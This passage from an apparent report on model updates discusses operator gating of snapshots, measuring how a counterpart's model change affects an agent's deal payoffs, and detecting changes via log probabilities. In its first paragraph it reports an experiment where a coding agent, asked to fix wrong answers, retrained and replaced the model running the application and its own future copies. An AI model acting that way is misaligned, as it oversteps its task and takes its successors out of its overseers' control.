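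For a gate to work, the operator must also be able to refuse the update. An operator who requests a snapshot can test its successor before switching, at least until the provider retires the old one. If the agent uses an alias, the new model may already be serving customers when the test begins, so the test can only detect problems after the update. Some updates come from the agent rather than the provider or operator. Irregular's *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems* (September 2026) describes a controlled experiment in which a coding agent, asked to fix an application's wrong answers, retrained and replaced the model that ran both the application and future copies of the agent.

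### Updates and dealings between agents

An operator can control whether its own agent's model is updated, but not whether a counterpart's is. The buyer in the opening example had no say in whether sellers moved from version A to version B. It needed to know J(π, c′) − J(π, c), the change in its own score when a counterpart changes from c to c′.

None of these studies measured that. They tested single models on questions, in conversations with a simulated user, or as judges. Log probability tracking can show that c has become c′, but a one-token reply to the letter x doesn't show how far the two versions would diverge over a fifty-message negotiation.

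Single-model tests may not even predict whether an update's effect on the model's counterparts is good or bad. An update that makes a chatbot less eager to please, like the one Kirgis and colleagues appear to have detected, would count as an improvement on their scale. The same update might make a seller's agent concede less, lowering the scores of the buyers it deals with. This is a guess, because nobody has measured both effects for a real update of this kind.

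When a provider serves an old and a new snapshot side by side, a tester could measure the effect of the replacement on buyers by running an unchanged buyer's agent against a seller's agent on each snapshot. The tester could run each version with and without the seller's saved records, because a new model can pick up habits from the records it inherits.

Operators can also look for changes in their own results by comparing an agent's payoffs against one counterpart in two periods, using the same permutation test that Chauvin and colleagues apply to log probabilities. If payoffs run from 0 to 1 with a standard deviation of 0.3, and there are 200 deals in each period, the smallest change they could reliably detect is about 0.08. With 10 deals in each, it is about 0.38, which is still small enough to detect a fall from 0.9 to 0.4 when a seller switches to version B.

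An operator can't tell from payoffs alone whether the counterpart has a new model, has learned from experience or is following new instructions. If the operator knows which endpoint the counterpart uses, it could help to send that endpoint the prompt "x" every hour and record the log probabilities of the reply. A shift in these just before payoffs fell would suggest that the model had changed. If they stayed steady, learning or new instructions would be more likely, because the counterpart's notes and prompts don't affect the endpoint's reply to the operator's "x".
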